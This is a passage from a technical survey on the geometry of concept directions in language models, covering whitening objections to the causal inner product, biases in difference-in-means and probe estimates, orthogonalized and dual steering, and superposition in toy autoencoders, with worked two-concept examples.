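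They prove that the animal vector is orthogonal to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors, and to the difference between the vectors for two kinds of animal, such as birds and mammals. The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a perpendicular part for whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals. The mammal and animal vectors are not orthogonal to each other, which is reasonable because being a mammal implies being an animal. Measurements on Gemma-2B agreed with these predictions for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of categories.

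### The whitening objection

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that whitening alone produces these right angles. They ran the hierarchy code on new categories and found that words for joy were scattered around 0 on the sadness axis, where they had expected negative values. They got similar results with five categories of unrelated words, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and with real animal categories after replacing the model's unembeddings with random, untrained ones.

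If a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the unembeddings exactly orthogonal. For example, suppose six tokens have vectors of length 1, each along its own axis, and the first three form a category with the vector (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). Suppose the first token alone is a subcategory, with the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting the category's vector from the subcategory's gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and the dot product of this difference with the category's vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The predicted right angle therefore appears even though the category has no meaning.

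Real vocabularies have more tokens than the model has dimensions (d), so the right angles are only approximate. Golechha and colleagues conclude that a causal inner product would have to be clearly smaller than the chance level of 1/√d, or 0.016 for LLaMA-2 7B, to show anything about the model. If the whitened vectors have equal lengths, whitening also forces the mean squared cosine between different tokens to be about 1/d − 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, whatever the model has learned. For LLaMA-2 7B, this gives a typical cosine of 0.015.

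Comparing the hierarchy results with random vectors does not help much either. Lee and colleagues point out that if a random vector r replaces the animal vector, the dot product of r with the mammal vector minus r is roughly minus the squared length of r. This is far from 0 regardless of the concept involved, so the contrast with the real vectors is nearly automatic.

The joy and sadness result is the weakest part of the objection. If a text can express both emotions or neither, they are causally separable, and Park and colleagues would want them orthogonal. The results for meaningless categories and untrained vectors are more damaging, because they show that right angles would appear even if the model had learned nothing about the concepts.

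*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) concludes that hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. It uses how often words appear near each other to predict that the main axes of variation among word vectors will separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. It reports this pattern in word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, and in large language models.

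### What survives the objection

Training, rather than whitening, must explain why the counterfactual pairs for 26 concepts in LLaMA-2 point in consistent directions. In an untrained model, the vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" are unrelated, so the step from "king" to "queen" is nearly orthogonal to the step from "man" to "woman".

The overlaps between concepts are also informative, because chance predicts values close to 0. Some of them arise partly because word pairs for different concepts share a word, though. For example, "accept" is the first word in a pair with "accepts" for one concept and with "accepted" for another. If whitened words are orthogonal and equally long, two differences that start from the same word have a cosine of 0.5, even if the words are unrelated. This may explain much of the overlap among verb concepts, but it is less likely to explain the overlap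 between capitalization and language. A large causal inner product is therefore better evidence that two concepts are related in a model than a small one is that they are separate.

The steering results still provide some evidence. Adding a multiple of the gender vector changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by that multiple times the causal inner product of the gender direction with γ("queen") − γ("king"). This inner product is the alignment from the first test, measured here through the model's output, and an untrained model would not show it for pairs left out of the average. The lack of effect on capitalization is weaker evidence, because most directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal to γ("King") − γ("king") anyway.

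### Tests across languages

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to four Germanic and four Romance languages. They studied all 28 language pairs and 3 other concepts in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most of the directions for pairs with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. They concede that whitening in many dimensions can cause this, so they focus on the exceptions, which followed known relations between the languages. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese also partly separated French texts from Spanish ones. As in LLaMA-2, directions involving German overlapped with capitalization, so some of the structure may reflect spelling conventions rather than meaning.

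Languages within a family also formed the corners of a simplex, a triangle generalized to more dimensions. This is weak evidence of a learned hierarchy, because Golechha and colleagues also got simplices from random categories. Steering shifted the odds between individual words in the expected direction, but Marinov and colleagues found little reliable control over the text the models generated.

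Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether whitening helps transfer a concept direction from one language to another. The usual method finds the rotation that best maps one language's vectors onto the other's. They compared it with a version that whitened each language's vectors first, in 17 models and four language pairs. As a control, they also whitened with the same variances assigned to random directions. Real whitening beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, and the random control did so in 51.0%.

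They conclude that the specific directions of variance contributed nothing, but whitening of either kind hardly helped, so there was almost no benefit to attribute to those directions. Their formula also rescales concept vectors in the way that suits unembeddings. Park and colleagues' theory requires the opposite rescaling for context vectors, so the test is fair only for directions that came from unembeddings.

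Another finding by Acharya and colleagues fits the theory better than they suggest. They measured where concept directions lie relative to the axes along which the unembeddings vary. On average, half of the squared length of a direction estimated from activations lay along the lowest-variance axes, which together held 7% of the variance, compared with 24% for random directions. The two Llama 3.2 models and one other model did not show this difference. Directions estimated from unembeddings, which they tested in four models, leaned towards the high-variance axes instead. They propose that models move meaning away from axes that carry grammar. But in the theory, multiplying an unembedding direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives the matching steering vector. This divides the direction's component along each axis by the variance there, so the steering vector should lean towards low-variance axes more than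 the unembedding direction does.

### Limits of the last layer

The theorems concern the context vector just before the model computes its output. Lee and colleagues warn against using them to justify claims about earlier layers, and Park and colleagues leave those layers to future work. This restriction is serious because studies of sentiment and toxicity found steering most effective in the middle layers. Even at the last layer, a single inner product may be too simple. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that no flat geometry is enough to capture meaning there, and they propose dual steering, a method that accounts for the curvature.

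Other researchers study activations inside the model, which change with the input, instead of the fixed unembeddings. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines an inner product for these activations. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies hierarchies across intermediate layers and includes names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth," which it treats as a kind of baseball player.

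The need for single-token pairs is a particular problem for safety research. Golechha and colleagues note that it is unclear how to define truthfulness or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with such pairs, and the same applies to harmfulness and refusal. An analyst who wants to whiten directions for these concepts has no vocabulary list to average over and must use activations from a sample of texts, as some concept-erasure methods also do. In the two-concept example, the cosine between harmfulness and refusal is −0.6 in a sample with the natural mix of requests and refusals and 0 in a balanced sample, even though the model is the same.

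## How estimating a direction mixes in correlated concepts

The mix of texts in a sample affects the estimated concept directions, as well as the angles between them after whitening. Analysts can't look up u and v in a trained model, so they estimate them from examples. Examples of one concept usually contain correlated concepts too, so the estimates can overlap even if the model keeps the two concepts at right angles.

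### Overlap that comes from the texts

In Case 1, difference in means mixes B into the estimated direction for A. Four fifths of the texts with A = +1 also have B = +1, so the average activation over all texts with A = +1 is (1, 0.6). The average for the texts with A = −1 is (−1, −0.6). The difference is (2, 1.2), or (1, 0.6) per unit of A, and the same steps give (0.6, 1) for B. The cosine between these estimates is 1.2/1.36, or about 0.88, although u and v are orthogonal.

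If the correlation is ρ, the estimate for A is u + ρv and the estimate for B is v + ρu. When u and v are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the estimates is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²), which is almost 2ρ when ρ is small. A correlation of 0.1 gives a cosine of about 0.2, more than ten times the chance level in a model with 4,096 dimensions. In case 2, the estimates are (1.36, 0.48) and (1.2, 0.8), and their cosine is 0.97 instead of the true 0.6. An analyst would therefore get similar results from two models that store the concepts differently.

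Reading case 1 along the estimate (1, 0.6) gives a + 0.6b, the same mixture as reading along u in case 2. The alarm for harmful requests therefore has the same weakness, but this time the analyst's data causes it. Steering with the estimate also mixes the concepts, because adding (1, 0.6) to an activation raises A by 1 and B by 0.6.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a correlation like this. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and computed each steering vector by subtracting the mean over all concepts from the concept's own mean. One set of examples had a natural mix of topics, and another of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. With the skewed set, the cosine between the steering vector and the topic direction reached 0.849, and the steering score,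 which combines concept strength, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

Such correlations also arise by accident. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an age direction that also changed the gender of the people in the images, because it was built from prompts such as "young woman" and "old man". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a less obvious case. Analysts subtract the average activation for a model's wrong answers from the average for its right ones. If most of the errors fall in one answer class, the resulting direction largely encodes a preference for one label over the other. Using the first principal component instead of the difference in means did not help.

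### What a linear probe does instead

A least-squares probe minimizes the average squared difference between its output and the concept's value. To compute it, we multiply the covariance of the activations with the concept by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. In case 1, the covariance with the concept is (1, 0.6), the same as the difference-in-means estimate. Multiplying by the inverse matrix removes the contribution of B and leaves (1, 0), which is u.

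This works only without noise. Adding independent noise with variance 1 to each coordinate changes the rows of the covariance matrix to (2, 0.6) and (0.6, 2). The probe becomes about (0.45, 0.16), which points 20 degrees from u towards v. By symmetry, the probe for B is about (0.16, 0.45), and the cosine between the two probes is 0.65. As the noise grows, the probe's direction approaches (1, 0.6), so a probe trained on very noisy data has nearly the same bias as difference in means.

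The noisy probe is still the best linear predictor of A for texts with this mix of concepts, because B is evidence about A. But B pushes the score the wrong way in the 20% of texts where only one of the two concepts is present. A harmful request scores about 0.62 on average if the model refused it and 0.29 if it did not.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use a distinction from neuroimaging to explain when each method is appropriate. A pattern is the direction in which activations move when a concept changes, and a filter is the direction from which an analyst can best read the concept. Difference in means estimates the pattern. A least-squares probe estimates the filter, which is tilted away from directions in which activations vary for other reasons. They recommend the pattern for specifying what a model may rely on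 and the filter for detection. Their derivation assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the texts used for estimation. The table shows how much the estimates depend on this assumption. "Balanced" means that all four kinds of text are equally common, and the true direction of A is (1, 0) in both cases.

| Texts | Estimate of A's direction | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
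| As they occur | Difference in means | (1, 0.6) | (1.36, 0.48) |
| As they occur | Probe, no noise | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) |
| As they occur | Probe, noise variance 1 | (0.45, 0.16) | (0.43, 0.04) |
| Balanced | Difference in means | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Balanced | Probe, no noise | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) |
| Balanced | Probe, noise variance 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.45, −0.13) |

Difference in means finds A's direction whenever the texts are balanced, with or without noise. The correlation doesn't affect the noise-free probe, but in case 2 it finds the separate probe for A instead of u, because it has to cancel the overlap with v.

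Fel and colleagues compared least-squares and difference-in-means directions on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, using training images in which the background always matched the type of bird. They trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on the background direction, then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each classifier handled worst. Penalizing the least-squares direction gave an accuracy of about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Penalizing the difference in means raised these figures to above 95% and 94%. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) had already found in two-dimensional toy data that a classifier's weights can point away from a concept's true direction while a pattern-based vector recovers it. These results favour difference in means for interventions, but only if the analyst can first break the correlation in the data.

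### Breaking the correlation in the data

Counterfactual pairs remove the correlation by changing A while keeping B the same. In case 1, a text with A = +1 and B = +1 has the activation (1, 1), and its partner with A = −1 has (−1, 1). Half the difference is (1, 0), whichever value of B the two texts share.

Without pairs, an analyst can balance the data. Of 1,000 texts in the running example, 400 have both concepts, 400 have neither, 100 have only A and 100 have only B. Keeping 100 texts from each of these four groups removes the correlation but discards 600 texts. Regressing the activations on the labels for both concepts uses all the texts. For two concepts like these, the result for A is the difference-in-means estimate for A minus ρ times the estimate for B, all divided by 1 − ρ². In case 1 this is ((1, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0.6, 1))/0.64 = (1, 0), and the result in case 2 is also (1, 0). The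 amount to subtract depends on the correlation between the labels, not on the angle between the vectors.

Both methods need labels for every concept that might interfere, and neither works if two concepts always occur together (a correlation of 1). The regression then divides by zero, and no other method could separate the concepts using those texts either. If only one of the four combinations of present and absent concepts is missing, the regression still gives an answer, but it assumes that the model would combine the two concepts in that case the same way as in the others.

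Truthfulness is hard to isolate with pairs of sentences. Changing "Paris is the capital of France" to "Rome is the capital of France" makes the sentence false, but it also changes the city and makes the sentence much less familiar. An analyst can add unfamiliar truths and popular misconceptions so that truth and familiarity are no longer correlated, but would have to think of every other confound as well.

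Sycophancy poses a similar problem because it often comes with warmth. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, wanted to make a model less sycophantic without making it cold, as one might for a therapy chatbot. They used language models to generate a warmth dataset, then plotted its activations together with those from an existing sycophancy dataset. The region for answers that are warm but not sycophantic, which a developer would want the model to produce, was almost empty. They think some items inherently show both traits, although each was meant to show only one.

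### Subtracting one estimate from the other

When balanced data are unavailable, the usual repair is to make the estimated directions orthogonal. In case 1, we subtract 0.88 times (0.6, 1) from (1, 0.6) to remove its component along (0.6, 1). This leaves (0.47, −0.28), which is proportional to (1, −0.6). Adding (1, −0.6) to an activation raises A by 1 and lowers B by 0.6, so the spillover into B stays the same size but changes sign. If A is the model's recognition of harmful requests and B is refusal, a developer who strengthened recognition this way would make the model refuse less.

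The subtraction goes too far because the estimate for B already contains some of A. Removing the true direction v = (0, 1) from (1, 0.6) would have left the right answer, (1, 0). Xenos and colleagues similarly used topic labels to find the planted topic direction and removed it from the steering vector. The score rose from 0.306 to 0.583, slightly above its value with the natural mix of topics.

Analysts can also orthogonalize symmetrically by replacing both estimates with the closest pair of perpendicular vectors of length 1. In case 1 this recovers u and v exactly, but only because the model's own directions are orthogonal and the bias is the same for both concepts. In case 2 it replaces the estimate for A with about (0.95, −0.32), which is 18 degrees from u.

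In case 2, however, knowing u and v exactly isn't enough to determine which vector to add. Removing u's component along v gives (0.64, −0.48). The table shows how much adding each vector changes B, depending on how later layers read B.

| Vector added in case 2 | Change in B, read along v | Change in B, read with (0, 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| u = (1, 0) | +0.6 | 0 |
| u with v removed, (0.64, −0.48) | 0 | −0.6 |
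| Symmetric version, (0.95, −0.32) | +0.32 | −0.40 |

If later layers read B along v, the orthogonalized vector is the right one to add. If they read B with the separate probe, adding u already leaves B unchanged, and orthogonalizing u introduces an effect on B. The symmetric version affects B in both cases. To choose among these vectors, an analyst has to find out how the model reads B, for example by adding each one and measuring the effect.

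### Orthogonalized vectors in language models

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, made this kind of measurement for the Big Five personality traits in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-8B. They steered each model up and down along one trait at a time and had GPT-4o-mini rate all five traits in its answers on a five-point scale. In Llama, steering openness changed the openness rating by 3.1 points and the neuroticism rating by 3.5 points in the opposite direction. After they made the five vectors orthogonal with the symmetric method, steering openness still changed the two ratings by 2.9 and 3.0 points. When they steered agreeableness, the largest change in another trait's rating grew from 2.8 to 3.1 points.

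This is good evidence that orthogonal steering vectors do not guarantee separate effects on behaviour, but it does not show where the side effects come from. Later layers might read the traits along overlapping directions, the vectors might still mix traits, or the judge might rate outgoing text as less neurotic regardless of the vector. Bhandari and colleagues also report that the orthogonalized vectors made the text less fluent, though they took their baseline fluency scores from an earlier paper. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that strict orthogonality substantially weakened steering, so it orthogonalized only pairs of traits with a cosine above 0.5.

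Side effects can also occur without any such repair. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), no two of the five steering vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, but steering one trait still changed others.

Ogasawara and colleagues kept the original steering vectors but changed how far they moved activations along each one. They measured an activation with separate probes, like those for case 2, then moved it along the steering vectors until both measurements reached chosen levels. Without steering, Llama 2 7B Chat chose the sycophantic answer in 85% of test questions and the warm answer in 61.5%. Adding a warmth vector while subtracting a sycophancy vector reduced these to 51.5% and 30%. The new method gave 51.5% and 43%, so it preserved some of the warmth, but the model still chose the warm answer much less often than it did without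 steering.

They also tested pairs of traits such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, whose vectors had a cosine of 0.87. For pairs with strongly overlapping vectors, the new method reduced how much one trait's score varied with the strength of steering on the other, from 1.51 to 0.83 on average. It also reduced the effect of short-sightedness on wealth-seeking from 0.57 to 0.22, even though those vectors were already nearly orthogonal. Most of that improvement must have come from setting a level instead of adding a fixed amount, since setting a level without the separate probes gave 0.23. The separate probes helped mainly by making the order of steering irrelevant. Without them, the variation for strongly overlapping pairs was 0.98 if the analyst set the measured trait first and 0.36 if the analyst set it second.

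### Separating concept vectors after training

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) encouraged concept vectors to be orthogonal while estimating them. For two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, they started with pattern-based vectors, which have the same direction as differences in means. They then adjusted all the vectors together to minimize the sum of two terms. One measures how poorly each vector accounts for the change in activations when its concept is present, and the other penalizes departures from right angles and unit length.

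The first dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of faces labeled for 40 attributes. Attributes that often appeared together, such as high cheekbones and smiling, began with similar vectors. The second, FunnyBirds, contains 50 kinds of computer-generated birds, and the researchers created a correlation by giving 70% of the birds with a certain beak a matching tail. After 300 rounds of adjustment, the vectors were orthogonal or nearly so in every experiment.

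The test of whether the vectors still represented their concepts was AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. Average AUROC usually rose at first and then settled slightly below its starting value. In CelebA, "pale skin" gained the most and "young" lost the most. In tests on VGG16 with orthogonality penalty weights spanning 20 orders of magnitude, weights between 0.0001 and 1 gave full orthogonality and a good AUROC, while much larger weights made AUROC collapse.

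AUROC cannot show whether the vectors are free of other concepts, though. In case 1 without noise, the true direction (1, 0), the contaminated estimate (1, 0.6) and the overcorrected estimate (1, −0.6) all score every text with A above every text without it, so all three have an AUROC of 1.

The steering experiments are therefore more informative. In a model that generates faces, adding the original "necktie" vector also produced moustaches and glasses, while the adjusted vector added a necktie and changed the rest of the face much less. This comparison rests on a few example images. In a more controlled test, Erogullari and colleagues stamped a date on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a VGG16 classifier would learn to use the stamp as a shortcut. They also put a white box on half of the stamped images and 10% of the rest, then removed the stamp's direction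 from the classifier's activations.

With the original vector, accuracy improved only slightly when every test image had a stamp, and it dropped sharply on clean images. With the adjusted vector, the classifier did well on both kinds of image. The stamp and the box are unrelated and appeared together only because the researchers put them there, so the network may well have had separate directions for them, as in case 1. The same adjustment is less certain to help with harmfulness and refusal, which may overlap in the model itself.

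Xenos and colleagues propose a method that needs no labels for the interfering concept. It finds a small set of directions along which activations are large for the target concept and small for the other concepts in the dataset, then keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along them. With the planted topic, this reduced the cosine between the steering vector and the topic direction to 0.071 and gave a steering score of 0.543. The method works here because the topic also varies among the examples of other concepts. If refusals appeared only among the harmful requests, the method would be unlikely to remove refusal from the steering vector.

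*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits a vector into parts instead. The method pairs each activation from texts that contain the concept with the most similar activation from texts that don't, then trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. An analyst can steer with each of the autoencoder's directions to see what it does, and keep the useful ones. But if two concepts change together in every pair, the differences contain no information that could separate them.

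### Why adding a probe mixes two kinds of vector

Analysts often steer by adding a probe to an activation, which can change other concepts even if the probe reads its own concept perfectly. In case 2, the noise-free probe for A is (1, −0.75). If later layers read A with this probe and B with (0, 1.25), adding the probe raises A by 1.56 and lowers B by 0.94. Adding u would have raised A by 1 and left B unchanged.

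Converting a probe into a steering vector requires an inner product. Yao and colleagues prove that without one, any rule that works the same way in every coordinate system maps every probe to zero. For a linear rule f, doubling every activation shows why. Steering vectors then double, but a probe w must halve to keep its readings the same, so f(w/2) = 2f(w). Since f is linear, f(w/2) also equals f(w)/2, so f(w) must be zero.

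In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues propose dual steering, which avoids this mismatch at the model's last layer. Suppose that after "He is my", a model gives "father" a probability of 36%, "mother" 4%, "uncle" 18%, "aunt" 2% and "friend" 40%. Ideally, steering from male to female would swap the probabilities of "father" and "mother", swap those of "uncle" and "aunt", and leave "friend" at 40%.

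Suppose each unembedding has a gender coordinate, which is −1 for male words, +1 for female words and 0 for "friend". It also has a coordinate for each relation (parent, parent's sibling and friend), which is 1 for words with that relation and 0 for the rest. Ordinary steering adds to the gender coordinate of the context vector. Before the softmax rescales the probabilities, this multiplies each female word's probability by some factor and divides each male word's by the same factor. When the factor is 3, male and female words are equally likely, but the total for the four family words has fallen from 60 to 36, while "friend" is still at 40. After rescaling, "friend" has 53%. The result is ideal only when the factor is 9.

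The odds of "father" against "uncle" are 2 to 1 throughout, so a test that compares odds between pairs of words could miss the leak to "friend". Park and colleagues used odds to test the causal inner product, but for this reason they now measure probabilities.

Dual steering adds the probe to a different vector, the average of all the unembeddings weighted by the model's current probabilities. In the example, the gender coordinate of this average is the probability of a female word minus that of a male word, and the other coordinates are the probabilities of the three relations. Adding a multiple of the gender probe changes only the gender coordinate, so "friend" stays at 40% at every step. The method then finds the context vector that produces the new average.

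### The theorem behind dual steering and its tests

The theorem assumes that the probe is exact, meaning that any two context vectors with the same reading give the concept the same probability. It also assumes that the probabilities factorize. The probability of "mother" must equal the probability of a parent word times the probability that the concept is female, and that second probability must be the same for every pair. The probabilities of words outside the pairs must not depend on the concept. The example satisfies both assumptions. A model would violate the second if, in the same context, it gave "mother" a higher probability than "father" but "uncle" a higher probability than "aunt".

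Among all context vectors that give the probe a chosen reading, suppose one has output probabilities with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original ones. The theorem states that this vector, if it exists, is a dual-steering result. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ, and its gradient is the change in the average unembedding. At the minimum, the gradient must be perpendicular to every move that keeps the reading fixed, so it must be a multiple of the probe.

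The divergence also splits into two parts, one from the change in the concept, weighted by the original probability of the paired words, and one from the change in everything else. The first part is the same for all the vectors under comparison because they have the same reading, so the vector that minimizes the total also minimizes the unwanted change. Ordinary steering lacks this guarantee because it corresponds to the divergence in the opposite direction, where the weight is the new probability of the paired words, which steering tends to reduce.

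In practice, Park and colleagues take small steps, each of which multiplies the probe by the inverse covariance of the unembeddings, much as the causal inner product does. But this covariance weights each token by its current probability, where the causal inner product weights all tokens equally, so it changes with the context. They also add a small constant to the covariance's diagonal. Without this constant, the step would be undefined if, for example, the model gave no probability to any female word.

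Experiments compared ordinary and dual steering on the language model Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images. The concepts for Gemma were verb forms and English to French, with over 300 word pairs, and those for MetaCLIP-2 included yellow to green and carrot to broccoli. Each probe was a difference in means, computed from either the context vectors or the average unembeddings. Both methods brought the target concept's probability close to 1. Dual steering did better on all three measures of side effects: the total probability of the paired words or images, the divergence for everything unrelated to the concept, and the change in ranking of those unrelated items.

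For a Gemma prompt ending with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while ordinary steering gave much of it to the word "to" along the way. When MetaCLIP-2 was steered from cat to dog for the caption "a photo of one cat", ordinary steering made an image of a cat with a dog the top match for part of the way. Ordinary steering sometimes preserved unrelated probabilities well, especially with probes from context vectors, but it could still change their ranking.

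Dual steering does not correct a biased probe. Park and colleagues estimated the Gemma probes from ordinary web text, where concepts are correlated, and found that the first assumption failed, since steered context vectors usually gave the target concept a lower probability than natural ones with the same probe reading. If an analyst estimates the probe for A as (0.45, 0.16), dual steering will also push the model towards B, because the method treats whatever the probe measures as the target concept.

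## What superposition predicts for unrelated and for correlated concepts

Directions can also overlap because a model has too few dimensions to give every concept its own orthogonal direction. A space with 4,096 dimensions holds at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model probably represents many more concepts than that. Theories of superposition are meant to predict which concepts' directions will overlap and how much the resulting interference matters. Their predictions are quite different for unrelated and correlated concepts.

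### Unrelated features in the toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied small autoencoders, networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. Each input is a list of feature strengths. A feature's strength is 0 in most inputs and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network stores the input as a sum of the features' directions, weighted by their strengths, like au + bv in the running example. To rebuild a feature, it takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts the directions and biases to reduce the squared error.

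Without the ReLU, the trained network gives orthogonal directions to the most important features and drops the rest, because storing more features than it has dimensions never lowers its loss. With the ReLU, it does the same if most features are active in every input, but once features are rare enough, it stores more of them than it has dimensions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains this with two features that share one dimension. The first has direction +1 and the second −1, so the activation is the first value minus the second. Applying a ReLU to the activation recovers the first feature, and applying it to the activation's negative recovers the second. Errors occur only when both features are active, because they then cancel. If each feature is independently 1 in 5% of inputs and 0 in the rest, both are active in only 0.25% of inputs, and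 the ReLU decoder explains about 95% of each feature's variance (an R² of about 0.95). The best linear decoder explains 50%, however rare the features are.

The same reasoning applies to larger networks. When features are rare, most inputs that contain any feature contain just one, so training mainly reduces the interference that one active feature causes in the readings of absent ones. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias removes small positive interference. The remaining problem resembles spreading points over a sphere. The trained networks formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, with features in different groups at right angles. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their toy model.

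Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total overlap between directions. It implies that n unit vectors in m dimensions have an average squared cosine of at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)) between pairs. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is therefore at least 0.030. It is 0.032 for random directions, so even the best arrangement has only slightly less overlap than a random one.

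### Correlated features in the toy model

Opposite directions would be a bad choice for correlated features, because two features that are usually active together would often cancel each other. Elhage and colleagues tested features that were always active together but varied independently in strength. When the network had enough room, it gave the features orthogonal directions. With less room, it placed them side by side, so that their interference was positive. With even less, it merged them into a single direction for their sum and lost the difference between them. Features that were never active together tended to get directions that interfered, often opposite ones.

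The tendency towards right angles was strong. In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, even though they were highly correlated and the network stored more features than it had dimensions. If such features are rare, the correlation between two of them is about 0.75, compared with 0.6 in the running example. But when both were active, the strength of one gave no information about the strength of the other, so interference between them was still noise.

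Correlations can also determine which features overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten networks on each kind of data, measured the cosines between pairs of feature directions in each network, and compared them across networks. With 30 classes in 10 dimensions, the cosines from different networks had an average correlation of 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.26 for inputs correlated in pairs and 0.88 for inputs correlated across the whole set. Overlaps between unrelated features would therefore usually fail Yao and colleagues' test of stability across training runs, but overlaps between correlated features could pass it.

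This stability can help adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a model err, work on more than one model. Shi and colleagues describe synthetic experiments in which the share of attacks that also worked on a separately trained network rose from 5% to 98% as correlations fixed the arrangement.

### How many features fit, and how far storage and reading can differ

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* bounds the number of dimensions a layer needs for a fixed linear probe to read each feature accurately whenever at most k features are active. For n features, a multiple of k² log n dimensions is enough, because random directions then have cosines below ε/k with one another, and the other active features together change a reading by less than ε. The paper also proves that nearly as many dimensions are necessary. The number of features a layer can store therefore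 grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, provided that few are active at once.

A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features that could have produced the activation needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each linear probe helps much less. This is consistent with the toy example in which two features share one dimension, because the theorem requires accuracy for every combination of up to k features, while the toy decoder does well on average by failing only on a rare combination.

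The paper proves that a feature's storage and reading directions can be almost orthogonal by constructing an example from nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, c₂, …, s and r. Feature i is stored along cᵢ + 3s and read with the probe cᵢ + 3r. Because all these vectors are nearly orthogonal, each probe has a dot product of about 1 with its own feature's storage vector and about 0 with every other. But a feature's storage and reading vectors are about 84 degrees apart, and the storage vectors of any two features have a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

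The vectors in this arrangement have a length of about 3.2, so the probes amplify noise. Small departures from right angles among the original vectors can also grow 16-fold, so the proof uses 256 times as many dimensions to compensate. If all lengths are close to 1, the construction is impossible, and each feature's two vectors must be nearly identical.

All the overlap in this example comes from the shared component 3s, so subtracting the average storage vector would remove it. An analyst who finds high cosines among many unrelated concepts should check for a shared component before concluding that the model fails to distinguish them.

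### When interference helps

The capacity theorem gives every combination of k features the same importance. Training gives more weight to common combinations, which makes correlation useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied the same type of autoencoder on correlated data. Before the ReLU, the reading of feature i is

|wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ,

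where fᵢ is the feature's value, wᵢ is its direction, bᵢ is its bias, and the sum runs over all other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If the other features carry information about fᵢ, interference can make the reading more accurate.

The clearest case is low-rank data, in which many features vary in only a few independent ways. Suppose the autoencoder has as many hidden dimensions as the data has independent ways of varying, its decoder is linear, and we measure every feature from its average. The best autoencoder then reconstructs the data exactly, so signal and interference add up to fᵢ. Since the signal is |wᵢ|²fᵢ, the interference is (1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ, which is always proportional to the correct value.

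For example, suppose twelve features represent the months, and each feature's value is the cosine of the angle between its month and today's date on a circular calendar. Two numbers specify the date's position on the circle, so two dimensions are enough to represent all twelve features. The best directions are evenly spaced, like the hours on a clock face, and each has a squared length of 1/6. One sixth of each feature's reading comes from its own signal, and the other five sixths come from interference. The directions for neighbouring months have a cosine of 0.87, but a linear decoder recovers all twelve features perfectly.

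This solution also needs smaller weights. Many networks are trained with weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. An autoencoder that relies on the ReLU to filter interference needs directions of length about 1, so this sum roughly equals the number of features. If the autoencoder uses the low-rank structure instead, the sum only needs to be about the number of dimensions. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the sum falls from about 10,000 to about 1,000. The reduction is larger when there are fewer dimensions per feature.

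The two-concept example shows both effects. The table gives the best linear autoencoder for concepts A and B, which agree in 80% of texts. Training minimizes the average squared error, summed over both concepts, plus the penalty times the sum of the squared weights.

| Dimensions | Penalty | Cosine between directions | Reading when A = +1 and B = +1 | Reading when A = +1 and B = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
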